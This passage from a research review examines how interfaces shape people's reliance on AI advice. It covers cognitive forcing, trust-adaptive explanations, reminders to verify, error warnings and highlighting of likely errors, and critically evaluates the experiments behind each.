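| High need for cognition: both choices right | 2% | 11% |
| Low need for cognition: both choices right | 3% | 6% |

Cognitive forcing helped people find the right ingredient to remove, by similar amounts for those who enjoy effortful thinking and those who enjoy it less. Only those who enjoy it more got both choices right significantly more often with forcing. They were already better at the task, so Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing could widen the gap between the groups. However, they did not report a direct test of whether the benefit differed between the groups, and the evidence for a difference comes mainly from the harder measure, getting both choices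 right.

People with a high need for cognition also liked the forcing designs less than immediate explanations, while the other group rated the two about equally. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest that stricter forcing might suit people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, because it might help them more and they might still accept it.

### Questions about an AI's work plan

Language models often produce long documents instead of single suggestions, so it is less clear what users should think about first. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, studied forcing as a defence against text that a language model has made up. Their "read first", "highlight" and "formulate" designs pushed people to consider their own decision first. *Who Does What?* (2026), which classifies the roles people give language models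 in decision-making, cites this study as evidence that forcing may even strengthen automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions about an AI's plan, the list of steps it proposes before writing a document. A flawed plan can spoil the whole document, but reading the plan takes much less time than checking every sentence of the draft. The 214 participants, from the United Kingdom and the United States, each reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced in advance for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarizing a news article. Three of the plans had an incorrect step, a missing step or irrelevant extra steps, and the drafts repeated these errors.

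Participants rated how ready the work was to use, then answered questions that depended on their group:

- **Assumptions:** participants picked at least one step of the plan and chose, from a short list, what the AI had assumed when it included that step. They could also write their own answer.
- **What if:** participants chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
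- **Both:** participants answered the assumptions question, then the what-if questions.
- **No questions:** participants clicked a button to continue.

Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers used this feedback to measure reliance. Accepting work that had an error counted as over-reliance, and rejecting work that had none counted as under-reliance.

The assumptions group had the lowest rates of both. Its over-reliance was significantly lower than that of the what-if group, but the difference was small (Cramér's V of 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1). Ghosh and colleagues call the assumptions question the most effective at reducing over-reliance, but in their main comparison, over-reliance in the assumptions group was not significantly lower than in the group without questions.

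The assumptions group rejected error-free work least often, and the group without questions rejected it most often. The assumptions group's low under-reliance suggests that the question did not simply make people warier, although the differences between groups could be due to chance.

A second analysis, which adjusts for the tasks and participants' traits, makes the size of the benefit hard to judge. In this analysis, the assumptions group judged an estimated 33% of the work correctly, compared with 52% for the group without questions and 58% for the what-if group. This reverses the order in the main results, although Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent. The task results are also reversed, with people doing better on flawed plans than on error-free ones. The second analysis may therefore have counted correct judgments as incorrect. If so, the assumptions question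 raised accuracy from about 48% to 67%, but if the figures are right as printed, it lowered accuracy from 52% to 33%.

Participants rated the assumptions question as the least mentally demanding, but the difference was significant only when compared with answering both kinds of questions. The overall mental load of the tasks did not differ measurably among the four groups. People who answered both kinds of questions found them the most helpful, but they did not catch significantly more errors than the other groups.

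In separate interviews, 12 people tried working with the assumptions question, with the what-if questions and without any questions. One had skimmed a draft without knowing how to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, they went back to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information missing from the source material. Others found the what-if questions useful but tiring, and one said the questions interrupted their thinking.

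The assumptions question also gave people more information than the what-if questions, because GPT-4o wrote a possible assumption and a false alternative for each step, while the what-if questions followed a fixed template. Some of the advantage may therefore come from this information about the plan, which makes the question partly an explanation. Everyone also rated the work once before answering any questions, so even the group without questions had to stop and judge it.

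### Intervening when trust is too high or too low

Forcing people to reflect on every answer wastes time when they already judge the advice well. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) intervened only when people trusted the AI a great deal or very little. Laypeople with university degrees answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI, with 30 laypeople or 20 doctors per condition.

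For every problem, participants answered first, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The measures of reliance cover only cases where the participant and the AI had disagreed.

Doctors' trust in the AI after one problem predicted how much they relied on it in the next. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Doctors therefore still made both kinds of error even though they had answered first.

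The researchers tried two kinds of explanation, both written by GPT-4o. When trust was 4 or lower, participants saw an argument for the AI's answer and had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. When trust was above 8, they saw one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. The results below are for laypeople with a well-calibrated or an overconfident AI, and for doctors with a well-calibrated AI.

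| | Supporting argument at low trust | Reasons for doubt at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Main error | Under-reliance fell by 13% to 31% | Over-reliance fell by 10% to 23% |
| Under-reliance and over-reliance added together | Fell by 9% to 38% | Fell by 19% to 36% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | Rose by 10% to 19% | Rose by 8% to 20% |

The middle row shows that the sum of over-reliance and under-reliance fell, so people must have followed the AI more selectively, rather than just becoming warier of it. If reasons for doubt had made them reject right and wrong advice equally, under-reliance would have risen as much as over-reliance fell, and the sum would have stayed the same.

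Showing the same kind of explanation every time worked less well. Always showing supporting arguments made the doctors' decisions less accurate. Laypeople with an overconfident AI who always saw reasons for doubt did worse when their trust was high than people who saw no explanation. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who see many misleading arguments stop trusting them, and that people examine reasons for doubt less closely when they see them every time. Showing both kinds, each at the appropriate level of trust, gave the best overall results for laypeople and doctors with a well-calibrated AI.

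Reasons for doubt both make people think and give them new information. A separate test with laypeople used only a pause. When trust was high, participants saw the AI's answer and had to wait ten seconds before deciding. This reduced the sum of the two errors and improved their decisions. When trust was low, participants saw a message for ten seconds before the answer, saying that the AI was thinking. This did not help. A pause may give people time to question advice they were about to accept, but someone who distrusts the AI gets no new reason to believe its answer.

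The explanations also helped when a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, replaced the simulated AI for the science questions. Under-reliance fell from 65.1% to 44.4% when trust was low, and over-reliance fell from 56.4% to 42.4% when trust was high. Across the low-trust and high-trust moments together, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 67.8%. People followed right advice more often than wrong advice by 31.8 percentage points, up from 16.5.

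These are some of the best results for any form of cognitive forcing, but the comparisons have a weakness. Although the researchers assigned people to conditions at random, the moments they compared were not randomly selected, because an explanation can change a person's trust and therefore which later cases count as moments of high or low trust. The method also depends on people reporting their trust after every problem. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from earlier answers and outcomes instead, they could not reliably identify when to intervene. Participants also learned the correct answer each time, which seldom happens with a chatbot.

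### Automatic cues to reflect during AI search

Singh, Taneja and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCues*, tested a gentler approach for people researching a topic with AI. Their tool combines a chatbot that searches the web with a space for notes and a box of short cues meant to prompt reflection. One cue appears at the start and another after the first question. Later cues, queued every two and a half minutes, encourage people to open sources, write down their own thoughts, ask follow-up questions or consider other perspectives. A language model helps decide whether to encourage people to do these things or praise them for already doing them, but the researchers wrote the messages in advance. The tool waits for a pause in the user's activity before it shows a cue, which users can ignore.

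The study had 146 participants in the United States, all college students or graduates. They spent up to 25 minutes researching whether to ban social media for people under 16, or whether to let students listen to music during exams. Some used the tool with the cues, and others used it without them.

With cues, people asked a significantly wider range of questions about music in exams, but not about social media, a topic they knew better. They did not open significantly more sources on either topic, but they were more confident in their final opinions.

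Higher confidence is a benefit only if people's judgments have also improved, and Singh and colleagues have not yet analysed the test of what participants learned. They also didn't measure how often people accepted right or wrong statements from the chatbot, so the study can't show whether the cues helped people tell right statements from wrong ones or affected how much they relied on correct advice. Participants in the LSAT study by Fernandes and colleagues already overestimated how well they had done with AI. A cue that makes people feel they have thought carefully could add to this overconfidence if they still don't open the sources.

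## Reminders to verify: a comparison of three interventions with 400 users

ChatGPT and other chatbots show a fixed line of text near their answers, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info". A designer can add such a reminder in minutes, and unlike cognitive forcing, it doesn't slow users down. But the same words appear with right and wrong answers, so, like a display that puts 80% on every answer, they don't show users which answers to doubt. A reminder can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it leads them to check and checking reveals the errors.

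### The experiment

Bo and colleagues compared a reminder with two other interventions in a randomized experiment with 400 online workers in the United States. They registered the design and analysis in advance and excluded three people who failed attention checks. Each person worked on two hard LSAT problems with five options each. Each person also estimated, from photographs, the number of chickpeas in one glass jar (403) and jellybeans in another (856).

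For each question, participants first gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. They then read advice that GPT-4o had written beforehand, answered again and gave a new confidence rating. On the LSAT problems, the researchers showed right and wrong advice equally often. For the jars, the advice came at five levels, from far too low to far too high. Participants earned $1.28 plus up to 26 cents for correct answers.

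The control group saw GPT-4o's answer with an explanation supporting it, so the experiment tests whether each of the other interventions improves on an ordinary explanation.

The reminder group received the same advice with a final sentence that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and warned that the chatbot might not know the user's full situation.

A third group saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted. The researchers marked words in red if GPT-4o had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. They told participants on every page that red meant uncertain and pink slightly uncertain, but not where the colours came from. The source matters because a low probability can mean only that the model could have phrased the same point differently, and a false claim can consist entirely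 of words with high probabilities. The next section covers highlighting that targets probable errors instead.

The fourth group received advice that only implied its answer, which is a form of cognitive forcing. On the LSAT problems, GPT-4o's advice gave reasons for an option without naming it. For the jars, the researchers deleted the last step of the calculation, so participants had the volumes of the jar and one chickpea but had to do the division themselves.

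### Results on the LSAT problems

Participants got 36.0% of the LSAT problems right on their own and 46.1% after reading the advice. According to Bo and colleagues, they would have reached 62.1% if they had always sided with whichever was right, their own answer or the advice.

The table covers the 87% of cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the advice. RLR is the share of good advice that people followed, RSR is the share of bad advice they resisted, and ARR is the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice. The last column is calculated from RLR and RSR with the formula for d′, the measure of discrimination used earlier.

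| | RLR | RSR | ARR | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 | 0.26 |
| Reminder | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62 | 0.70 |
| Highlighting | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| Implied answer | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.54 | 0.53 |

Only the reminder raised the ARR significantly (p = 0.04). People who saw it followed slightly more of the good advice and slightly less of the bad, although neither change alone was significant. Highlighting and implied answers both significantly increased resistance to bad advice, but people in those groups also followed less of the good advice, a drop that could be due to chance. If the drop is real, these two supports made people warier of advice in general, like Support A in the earlier example, though also somewhat better at telling good advice from bad.

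The difference matters when the AI is usually right. At the rates in the table, the reminder would help however accurate the AI is. Highlighting would help only if the AI is right in less than about 56% of the disagreements where either the user or the AI is right, and implied answers would help only if that share is below about 70%. This assumes that people resist bad advice equally often whether their own answer is right or wrong. Current models are right in a far larger share of their disagreements with untrained people on such problems, so highlighting and implied answers would probably both lead to fewer right answers.

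None of the three interventions significantly changed how many problems people got right, so the reminder's better ratio did not measurably improve accuracy.

### Estimating the contents of a jar

Nearly every estimate is at least slightly wrong, so advice about a jar counts as good if it is closer to the truth than the participant's own estimate. For example, advice of 544 for a jar of 403 chickpeas is good for someone who first guessed 100 but bad for someone who first guessed 350.

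Reliance is also a matter of degree. Bo and colleagues measured it with the weight of advice,

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who moves from 300 to 400 after reading advice of 500 has a weight of 0.5. The researchers calculated the reliance measures three times. They first counted any move toward the advice as reliance, then only moves of more than half the distance, and finally only moves of almost the whole distance.

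With the reminder, the ARR was 1.17, 1.38 and 1.91 on these three definitions, compared with 1.07, 1.32 and 1.45 in the control group. None of these differences was significant. On the strictest definition, people who saw the reminder adopted bad advice less often (21% of the time versus 32%), but they also seemed to adopt good advice less often (39% versus 47%).

Implied answers made people ignore both good and bad advice more often. Good advice moved people's estimates at all 67% of the time, down from 91%, and bad advice did so 57% of the time, down from 85%. Perhaps many participants decided that the missing calculation was not worth the effort. Highlighting had a milder effect. People still moved toward the advice, but they fully adopted good advice only 30% of the time, compared with 47% in the control group.

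The reminder may have worked better on the LSAT problems because people could act on it there. They could check each option against the passage, whereas someone who doubts an estimate of 544 chickpeas can only look at the photograph again. Fok and Weld's theory of explanations would predict this difference, since a request to verify adds little when the user has no way to verify. But Bo and colleagues did not test this, and the advice about the jars was also longer and more detailed.

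### Confidence, time and opinions

On the LSAT problems, across all four groups, people's confidence rose more when they had followed bad advice or rejected good advice than when they had decided correctly (p = 0.02). Within single groups, the difference was significant only for highlighting, so marking the model's uncertainty did not make people less sure of their mistakes.

The reminder did somewhat better. Among people who switched to the AI's answer on the LSAT problems, those who had seen the reminder gained less confidence when that answer was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.04). No other group showed this pattern, and no group showed it for the jars.

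Bo and colleagues also divided the time people spent on the advice by the time they had spent on their first answer. This ratio was about the same with the reminder as in the control group. Highlighting raised it significantly, and implied answers raised it most, to nearly double for the jars. The reminder had the best LSAT result and took the least extra time. The researchers suggest that it added just enough friction to interrupt a habit of accepting advice. It probably did not make people verify much, since careful checking would normally take longer.

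Participants found the advice less helpful with any of the three supports than without. Highlighting was the only support that also made them rate the advice as less accurate and less useful for their confidence. Participants who often used chatbots generally rated the advice higher but did not rely on it more.

### How strong is the evidence for the reminder?

The case for the reminder rests on one p-value. Bo and colleagues compared the ARR of each of three supports with the control group's, once for the LSAT problems and three times for the jars. Of these 12 comparisons, only the reminder's on the LSAT problems reached the threshold of 0.05, and one such result in 12 could easily happen by chance. A standard correction for just the three LSAT comparisons would lower the threshold to about 0.017, which the result would miss.

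The tests also seem to be one-sided, counting only differences in one direction. In one comparison, both groups followed 80% of the good advice and the p-value is 0.5, whereas a two-sided test of nearly equal shares gives a value close to 1. A two-sided test would raise the p-value of 0.04 to about 0.08.

The results also don't show that the reminder works better than the other supports, because the researchers compared each support only with the control group. The reminder's ARR of 1.62 is close to the 1.54 for implied answers, which had a p-value of 0.09.

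The sample of problems was also small. Each group had about 170 disagreements on the LSAT, all about the same two problems, one on cycle helmets and one on a missing neutron star. A reminder might help with the particular wrong arguments GPT-4o made about these problems but not with others. Participants could also earn a bonus for either of their two answers, so some may have changed their answer to improve their chances of being right once.

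Other features of the design could have hidden a benefit. Participants could not ask GPT-4o a follow-up question, and the researchers asked them not to consult outside sources, so they could verify an answer only by thinking about it again. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), people who received web search results alongside a language model's output became better at detecting its false statements, though they also rated the system lower. A reminder might help more where people can look things up and actually do so.

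Repeated use would probably weaken the effect. The median participant finished in under ten minutes and saw the reminder at most four times, but an office worker who sees the same sentence fifty times a day may soon stop reading it. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people stop noticing a warning that is usually unfounded, and suggest varying the wording or showing the reminder only when errors are especially likely.

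### A reminder in a university course

Two of the researchers had already tried a similar reminder in a classroom experiment. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave 199 computer science students at a Canadian university a tutor based on GPT-4 for a graded assignment on databases. For half of the class, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check them. On the first question, students answered on their own first and then revised their answer with the tutor's help.

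The question was hard and the tutor often gave misleading advice. Using the tutor lowered students' marks by an average of 0.10 out of 1, while their confidence in their answer rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Marks fell by 0.05 for students with the reminder and by 0.14 for those without it (p = 0.06).

This result can't show whether the reminder helped students tell good advice from bad, because when advice is mostly bad, anything that makes people follow it less will protect their marks. Students with the reminder did seem to change their answers slightly less often. They also wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22, which is a sign of closer engagement. Bo, Kumar and colleagues suggest that the reminder led them to explain their own thinking in more detail.

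When asked what they would like instead, students mentioned citations, links to the course material, and figures for the tutor's accuracy. Some did not want to do any checking at all. One wanted a guarantee that if they repeated the tutor's mistakes in an exam, those mistakes would count against the tutor.

### Warnings that the AI can make mistakes

A trial with medical students tested a warning in ChatGPT's own wording and found no effect. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, the students read feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for the other. Half of them also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

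Students changed their diagnosis in 15.3% of cases without the warning and 15.9% with it (p = 0.84). The estimate is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from less than half the odds of changing without the warning to more than two and a half times those odds. Students gave ChatGPT's opinion about half the weight that people typically give advice in such experiments. Kıyak and colleagues conclude that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could hardly lower their trust further. In the LSAT experiment, the control group followed 56% of the bad advice, which left much more room for improvement.

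The trial also had no right or wrong advice, because the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses. The trial therefore shows that a warning may fail to make people warier, but not whether it helps them recognize mistakes.

The best evidence in favour of general warnings comes from an experiment that tested them directly, *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed 419 people in the United States 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5. A third of the answers were correct. The researchers had asked the model to add a subtle falsehood to another third and an obvious one to the rest. In one example, the correct colour was white, the subtle falsehood was a "pale violet hue" and the obvious one was neon green. For about half the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

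| | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle falsehoods recognized | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Obvious falsehoods recognized | 48.4% | 57.4% |
| Average accuracy rating of correct answers (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 4.00 |

People given the warning recognized more of the false answers and rated the correct ones no lower. The difference between these effects was statistically significant (p = 0.008). The warning therefore seems to have helped people tell false answers from correct ones, although the effect was small and people still missed more than two-thirds of the subtle falsehoods.

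The conditions favoured the warning, because Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rate the accuracy of every answer. Participants were therefore already looking for errors, and two-thirds of the answers contained one. Someone who uses a chatbot to finish a task has a different goal and meets far fewer errors. The warning also changed participants' actions less than their ratings. They clicked "dislike" on false answers more often when they had seen the warning, but they were just as willing to "like" or share them.

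### Scepticism, verification and reliance

Some of this disagreement arises because researchers measure different things. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, June 2026), a review of how people respond to false AI output, separates three things that studies often treat as one. Scepticism is recognizing that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, which can fail to reveal an error. Reliance is whether the answer affects what the person decides.

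The lawyer with ten citations can go wrong at any of these points. They may doubt one of the decisions but file the brief anyway because they have no time to look it up. They may search for it, find a real case with a similar name, and wrongly conclude that the citation is sound. Or they may delete a good citation on suspicion alone. A general warning directly affects only scepticism, so it prevents an error only if the user then verifies the output successfully.

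All 18 studies in the review's table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and only two examine scepticism. So when a warning fails, researchers often can't tell whether people ignored it, checked and found nothing, or found the error and followed the advice anyway.

Blanchard and colleagues find that general warnings are among the easiest supports for organizations to add, but have the weakest and most mixed effects of those they cover. Besides the medical trial, they cite an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which warning people about AI as a source lowered their trust in it but did not reduce the influence of particular false statements. They consider providing sources more reliable because it makes checking easier, and describing where a system tends to fail more promising because it directs attention to risky content.

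The review's verdict is probably a little too harsh. It does not include the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, which found a benefit. It also presents the LSAT experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, but the results of that experiment suggest the opposite, if anything. People who saw the reminder did not rate the advice as measurably less accurate than the control group did, yet they used it somewhat more selectively.

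The legal cases in the review support its conclusion better. By May 2026, one database had listed 1,434 cases of AI hallucinations in legal proceedings, even though chatbots routinely warn of errors. Courts have treated invented citations as a lawyer's failure to verify. A warning may not protect the organization behind a chatbot either. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

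### How people say they check

Most people already know that generative AI can make mistakes, so they learn nothing new from a general warning. In May 2025, Google and the research institute of the Ad Council, an American non-profit that produces public-service advertising, surveyed 1,503 people representative of the US population (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). Seventy percent thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% thought it never does.

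The survey also asked respondents familiar with generative AI to describe in their own words whether, why and how they check its output. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who always do. A quarter of the 890 mentioned comparing the output with other sources, usually through a search engine or the links in the answer. Others read the output for anything odd, asked someone who knew the subject, or asked another AI tool the same question.

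Some people who rarely or never check said they used AI only for entertainment or unimportant tasks. Others said they had checked at first but stopped once the answers kept turning out right, or that checking would use up the time they had saved. These can be sensible reasons, since the value of a check depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. But a person who has stopped checking will not notice if the system does worse on a new kind of task.

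The respondents reported their own checking, and nobody observed it. People may describe themselves as more careful than they are, especially when a survey has just asked them about AI mistakes. Most people who used Theta, the fictional language model, never opened a link, though they had less at stake than a professional whose name is on the work.

Even people who describe their checking honestly may use a method that misses the worst errors. Eleven percent of the 890 said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. That works for an obvious error like neon green, but not for an invented court decision with a plausible name, court and year. Kelley and colleagues make the same point about errors that users can't easily spot.

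Respondents also marked words they liked or disliked in sample messages. In a message that said AI can make mistakes and asked users to verify the results, likes outnumbered dislikes by 4 to 1 for the request to verify, but by only 1.5 to 1 for the part about mistakes. Kelley and colleagues advise companies to give clear instructions for checking instead of repeating vague warnings, while still reminding new users that errors happen. Respondents also liked statements that AI is constantly improving, which would hardly help anyone find a mistake. Only an experiment could show whether the messages people will tolerate also lead them to check more.

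Many respondents wanted more than a request to verify. They asked how often AI is wrong, which kinds of answers are more reliable, and how to check quickly. One wrote that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI".

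## Marking passages likely to be wrong: a field experiment at Accenture

A reminder to verify applies equally to every sentence, so someone checking a long document still has to decide where to start. A designer can help by marking the passages most likely to be wrong, the way a spell-checker underlines misspelled words. If the marks fall mainly on real errors, readers can find those errors without checking everything.

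In the LSAT experiment by Bo and colleagues, highlighting words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability mostly made people warier. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the consulting firm Accenture instead tested marking probable errors and omissions. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (Gosline, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment in MIT Sloan Management Review.

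### The experiment

The participants were business research professionals at Accenture. Chakraborty (2024), the firm's chief responsible AI officer, puts their number at 140 in a commentary, *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*. The participants had 70 hours to write executive summaries of two company profiles, a familiar task that usually took one to two hours per summary without AI. For each summary, they received a text from ChatGPT and the prompt that produced it. They could use as much of the text as they liked and consult any source.

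The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups:

- **No marks:** participants saw the plain text.
- **Error marks:** orange highlighting showed statements that might be untrue, and blue text below the output listed material from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out.
- **Full marks:** participants saw the orange and blue marks, and purple highlighting on text that matched the prompt and other sources and was therefore likely to be correct.

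Participants learned that the marks belonged to a tool Accenture might develop. No such tool could yet produce them automatically, so the researchers made the marks by combining algorithms and human work. The marks in the experiment may therefore be more accurate than those of a real product.

### What the marks changed

People without marks missed more errors than people with marks, by 31% in the first summary and 10% in the second. The wording suggests these are relative differences, which would mean that for every ten errors people with marks missed, people without them missed about 13 in the first summary and 11 in the second. Gosline and colleagues do not report what share of the errors each group caught or whether the differences were statistically significant, so the benefit could be substantial or quite small.

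The results for omissions are clearer. People caught 17% of them without marks, 54% with error marks and 48% with full marks. Marks can therefore help people catch omissions, which confidence displays can't do. But people with marks caught only about half of the omissions, with the missing material listed below the text.

Full marks slowed the work by an average of 43% for the first summary and 61% for the second. Error marks alone caused no statistically significant delay, although with roughly 47 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate one. The purple highlighting therefore seems to have slowed people down without helping them find more problems.

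Gosline and colleagues describe the marks as "friction" that, like cognitive forcing, is meant to slow people down and make them think. But the group that slowed down most did not catch more omissions than the group with error marks alone. The marks may have helped mainly by showing people where to look.

Marks on correct or well-supported text can also reassure readers too much. In *HoT* (2025), people checked a language model's answers faster when highlights linked its reasoning to facts in the question, but were also more likely to accept the answers.

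Gosline and colleagues don't report how often participants removed or rewrote correct statements. Without this figure, readers can't tell how much the marks helped people distinguish wrong statements from correct ones and how much they made people warier of the whole text. No group received explanations, so the experiment can't show whether marks work better than explanations. Four of the article's seven authors worked at Accenture, which had developed the marking tool.

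After the task, the three groups gave nearly the same answer when asked whether they had become more aware of the types of errors to look for. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Gosline interprets this as a sign of overconfidence. But the question was not about how many errors participants thought they had found, so their answers cannot be compared with their performance. The marks may have helped people correct these two texts without teaching them much about AI errors in general.

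### Earlier experiments with search and code

Two experiments with much older models help explain when marks work. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose one car from each pair for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. In the first experiment, with 90 people, the AI search tool tended to give the wrong cargo space for one car. In the comparison that included that car, 47% of people using the AI tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of people using an ordinary search engine.

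In a second experiment, 120 people used AI search to make three comparisons. One group saw plain answers, a second saw measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the other measurements in green. In the last comparison, where the tool often gave a wrong measurement, 26% of people chose correctly without colours, 53% with red alone and 58% with both colours. All three groups did about equally well in the first two comparisons, where the answers were mostly right.

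The colours made people check more selectively. Among people whose first question covered the whole comparison, 5 of 24 who saw colours asked a useful follow-up question in the second comparison, and 15 of 31 did so in the third. Without colours, 2 of 19 did so in each comparison.

However, the researchers had arranged for the colours to be useful. They gave the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one in the third comparison. The wrong measurement was therefore likely to appear in red, and a follow-up question was likely to return the right one. The experiment doesn't show what people would do if a wrong measurement appeared in green.

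In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared two ways to choose which code to mark. Thirty programmers at a large technology company each corrected three short programs written by Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, with up to ten minutes for each program. One program had no marks, one had marks on the code to which Codex had assigned the lowest probability, and one had marks on the code that programmers were most likely to edit.

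| | No marks | Marks on improbable code | Marks on code likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per program | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Marked code left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Unmarked code left unchanged | 79.3% | 80.9% | 87.1% |

With marks on code likely to need editing, programmers worked significantly faster than with marks on improbable code, and added significantly less code than with no marks. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Marks on improbable code gave no measurable benefit over no marks.

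Codex's probabilities were a poor guide because, as in the LSAT experiment, a low probability may mean only that the model had other good options, such as a different name for a variable. Probabilities may have been more useful in the car experiment because Spatharioti and colleagues marked only measurements, which have one correct value.

The marks on code likely to need editing were unusually good because Vasconcelos and colleagues had other programmers correct the same three programs, then marked whatever at least four out of six had changed. As at Accenture, the marks required human work, whereas a real product would have to predict the edits to code nobody had yet corrected. Even with these marks, some participants wanted to know what was wrong. One said they couldn't tell whether to delete the marked code or add to it. A short explanation beside each mark might help, but the experiment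 did not test this.

### Errors without a mark

A detector also misses some errors, and readers may assume that unmarked text is safe. In an invented example, a text has ten errors, and a reader without help finds four. A detector then marks six of the ten, and the reader finds five of the marked errors but only one of the four unmarked ones. If all ten errors are equally easy to find without marks, the reader would have found an average of 1.6 of those four without the detector.

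| | Found without marks (average) | Found with marks |
|---|---|---|
| The six marked errors | 2.4 | 5 |
| The four unmarked errors | 1.6 | 1 |
| All ten errors | 4 | 6 |

The marks help overall, but they make the reader worse at finding the errors that the detector missed. If the invented court decision in the lawyer's brief is one of those errors, the marks could do more harm than good, even though fewer errors remain. Catching four in ten errors without marks is realistic for some tasks. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted.

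The Accenture experiment could have measured this effect, because the researchers deliberately left some errors unmarked, but Gosline and colleagues don't report results for those errors separately. If people who saw marks had caught more of the unmarked errors than people who saw none, that would have meant the marks made them more careful throughout the text, while catching fewer would have meant the marks falsely reassured them.

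In the code experiment, marking likely edits doesn't seem to have falsely reassured programmers into neglecting the unmarked code. Programmers who saw these marks left 87.1% of the unmarked code unchanged, and the reported rates imply that programmers without marks left about 87% of that same code unchanged too. Programmers without marks left a smaller share of all code unchanged (79.3%), but that figure includes the code that needed more editing.

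Results from one of the three programs weakly suggest over-reliance on the marks. Deleting a single marked zero was enough to pass all the tests, but the program still failed in one untested case. Three of the nine programmers who saw this mark submitted the program with that fault, as did two of the eleven who saw no marks. Those who saw the mark submitted the program slightly sooner, but these numbers are too small to show that the mark misled them.

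An older experiment, reported by CBS News, gives more reason for concern. Thirty-three students proofread a business letter, about half of them with Microsoft Word's spelling and grammar checker. Those with the checker left more errors, and the increase was largest among students with high verbal scores on the SAT, a college entrance exam. In this letter, the software missed as many errors as it caught and raised the same number of false alarms, so it was wrong much more often than a good checker would be.

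Doctors have used similar marks for much longer, in software that points out suspicious areas on breast X-rays. AuntMinnieEurope, a radiology news site, describes a study in which 50 readers judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, with and without such software. On average, the software made no difference. A later analysis found that it helped in some cases and did harm in others, depending on the reader's skill and the difficulty of the case. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, by Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, examines these mixed effects.

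The marks may do harm by changing where people look. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* suggests that people search a marked area first and the rest of the image less. People found more cancers when the researchers emphasized that the software could be wrong.

Marking passages based on a language model's uncertainty is especially risky. Some methods ask a model the same question several times and mark claims that change between answers. They miss confident errors, because the model repeats the same false claim each time. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a way to measure uncertainty in single passages, recommends telling users that low uncertainty does not guarantee a correct answer. It also advises designers to avoid displays that imply someone has verified the unmarked text.

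### How many errors automatic detectors find

A tool for everyday use has to find errors without the human help available at Accenture. One option is to ask a language model to review the text. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, using 30 computer programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean. Each contained five planted errors.

A review by Claude in a new session and another by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together matched 56.7% of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Claude matched 42.7%. But 56.7% was the best result among the pairs of sessions Song compared, and the same two models matched as few as 44.7% in other sessions. GPT-5.4 is also a strong reviewer, which partly explains why its review adds more than a second one by Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than one by each model.

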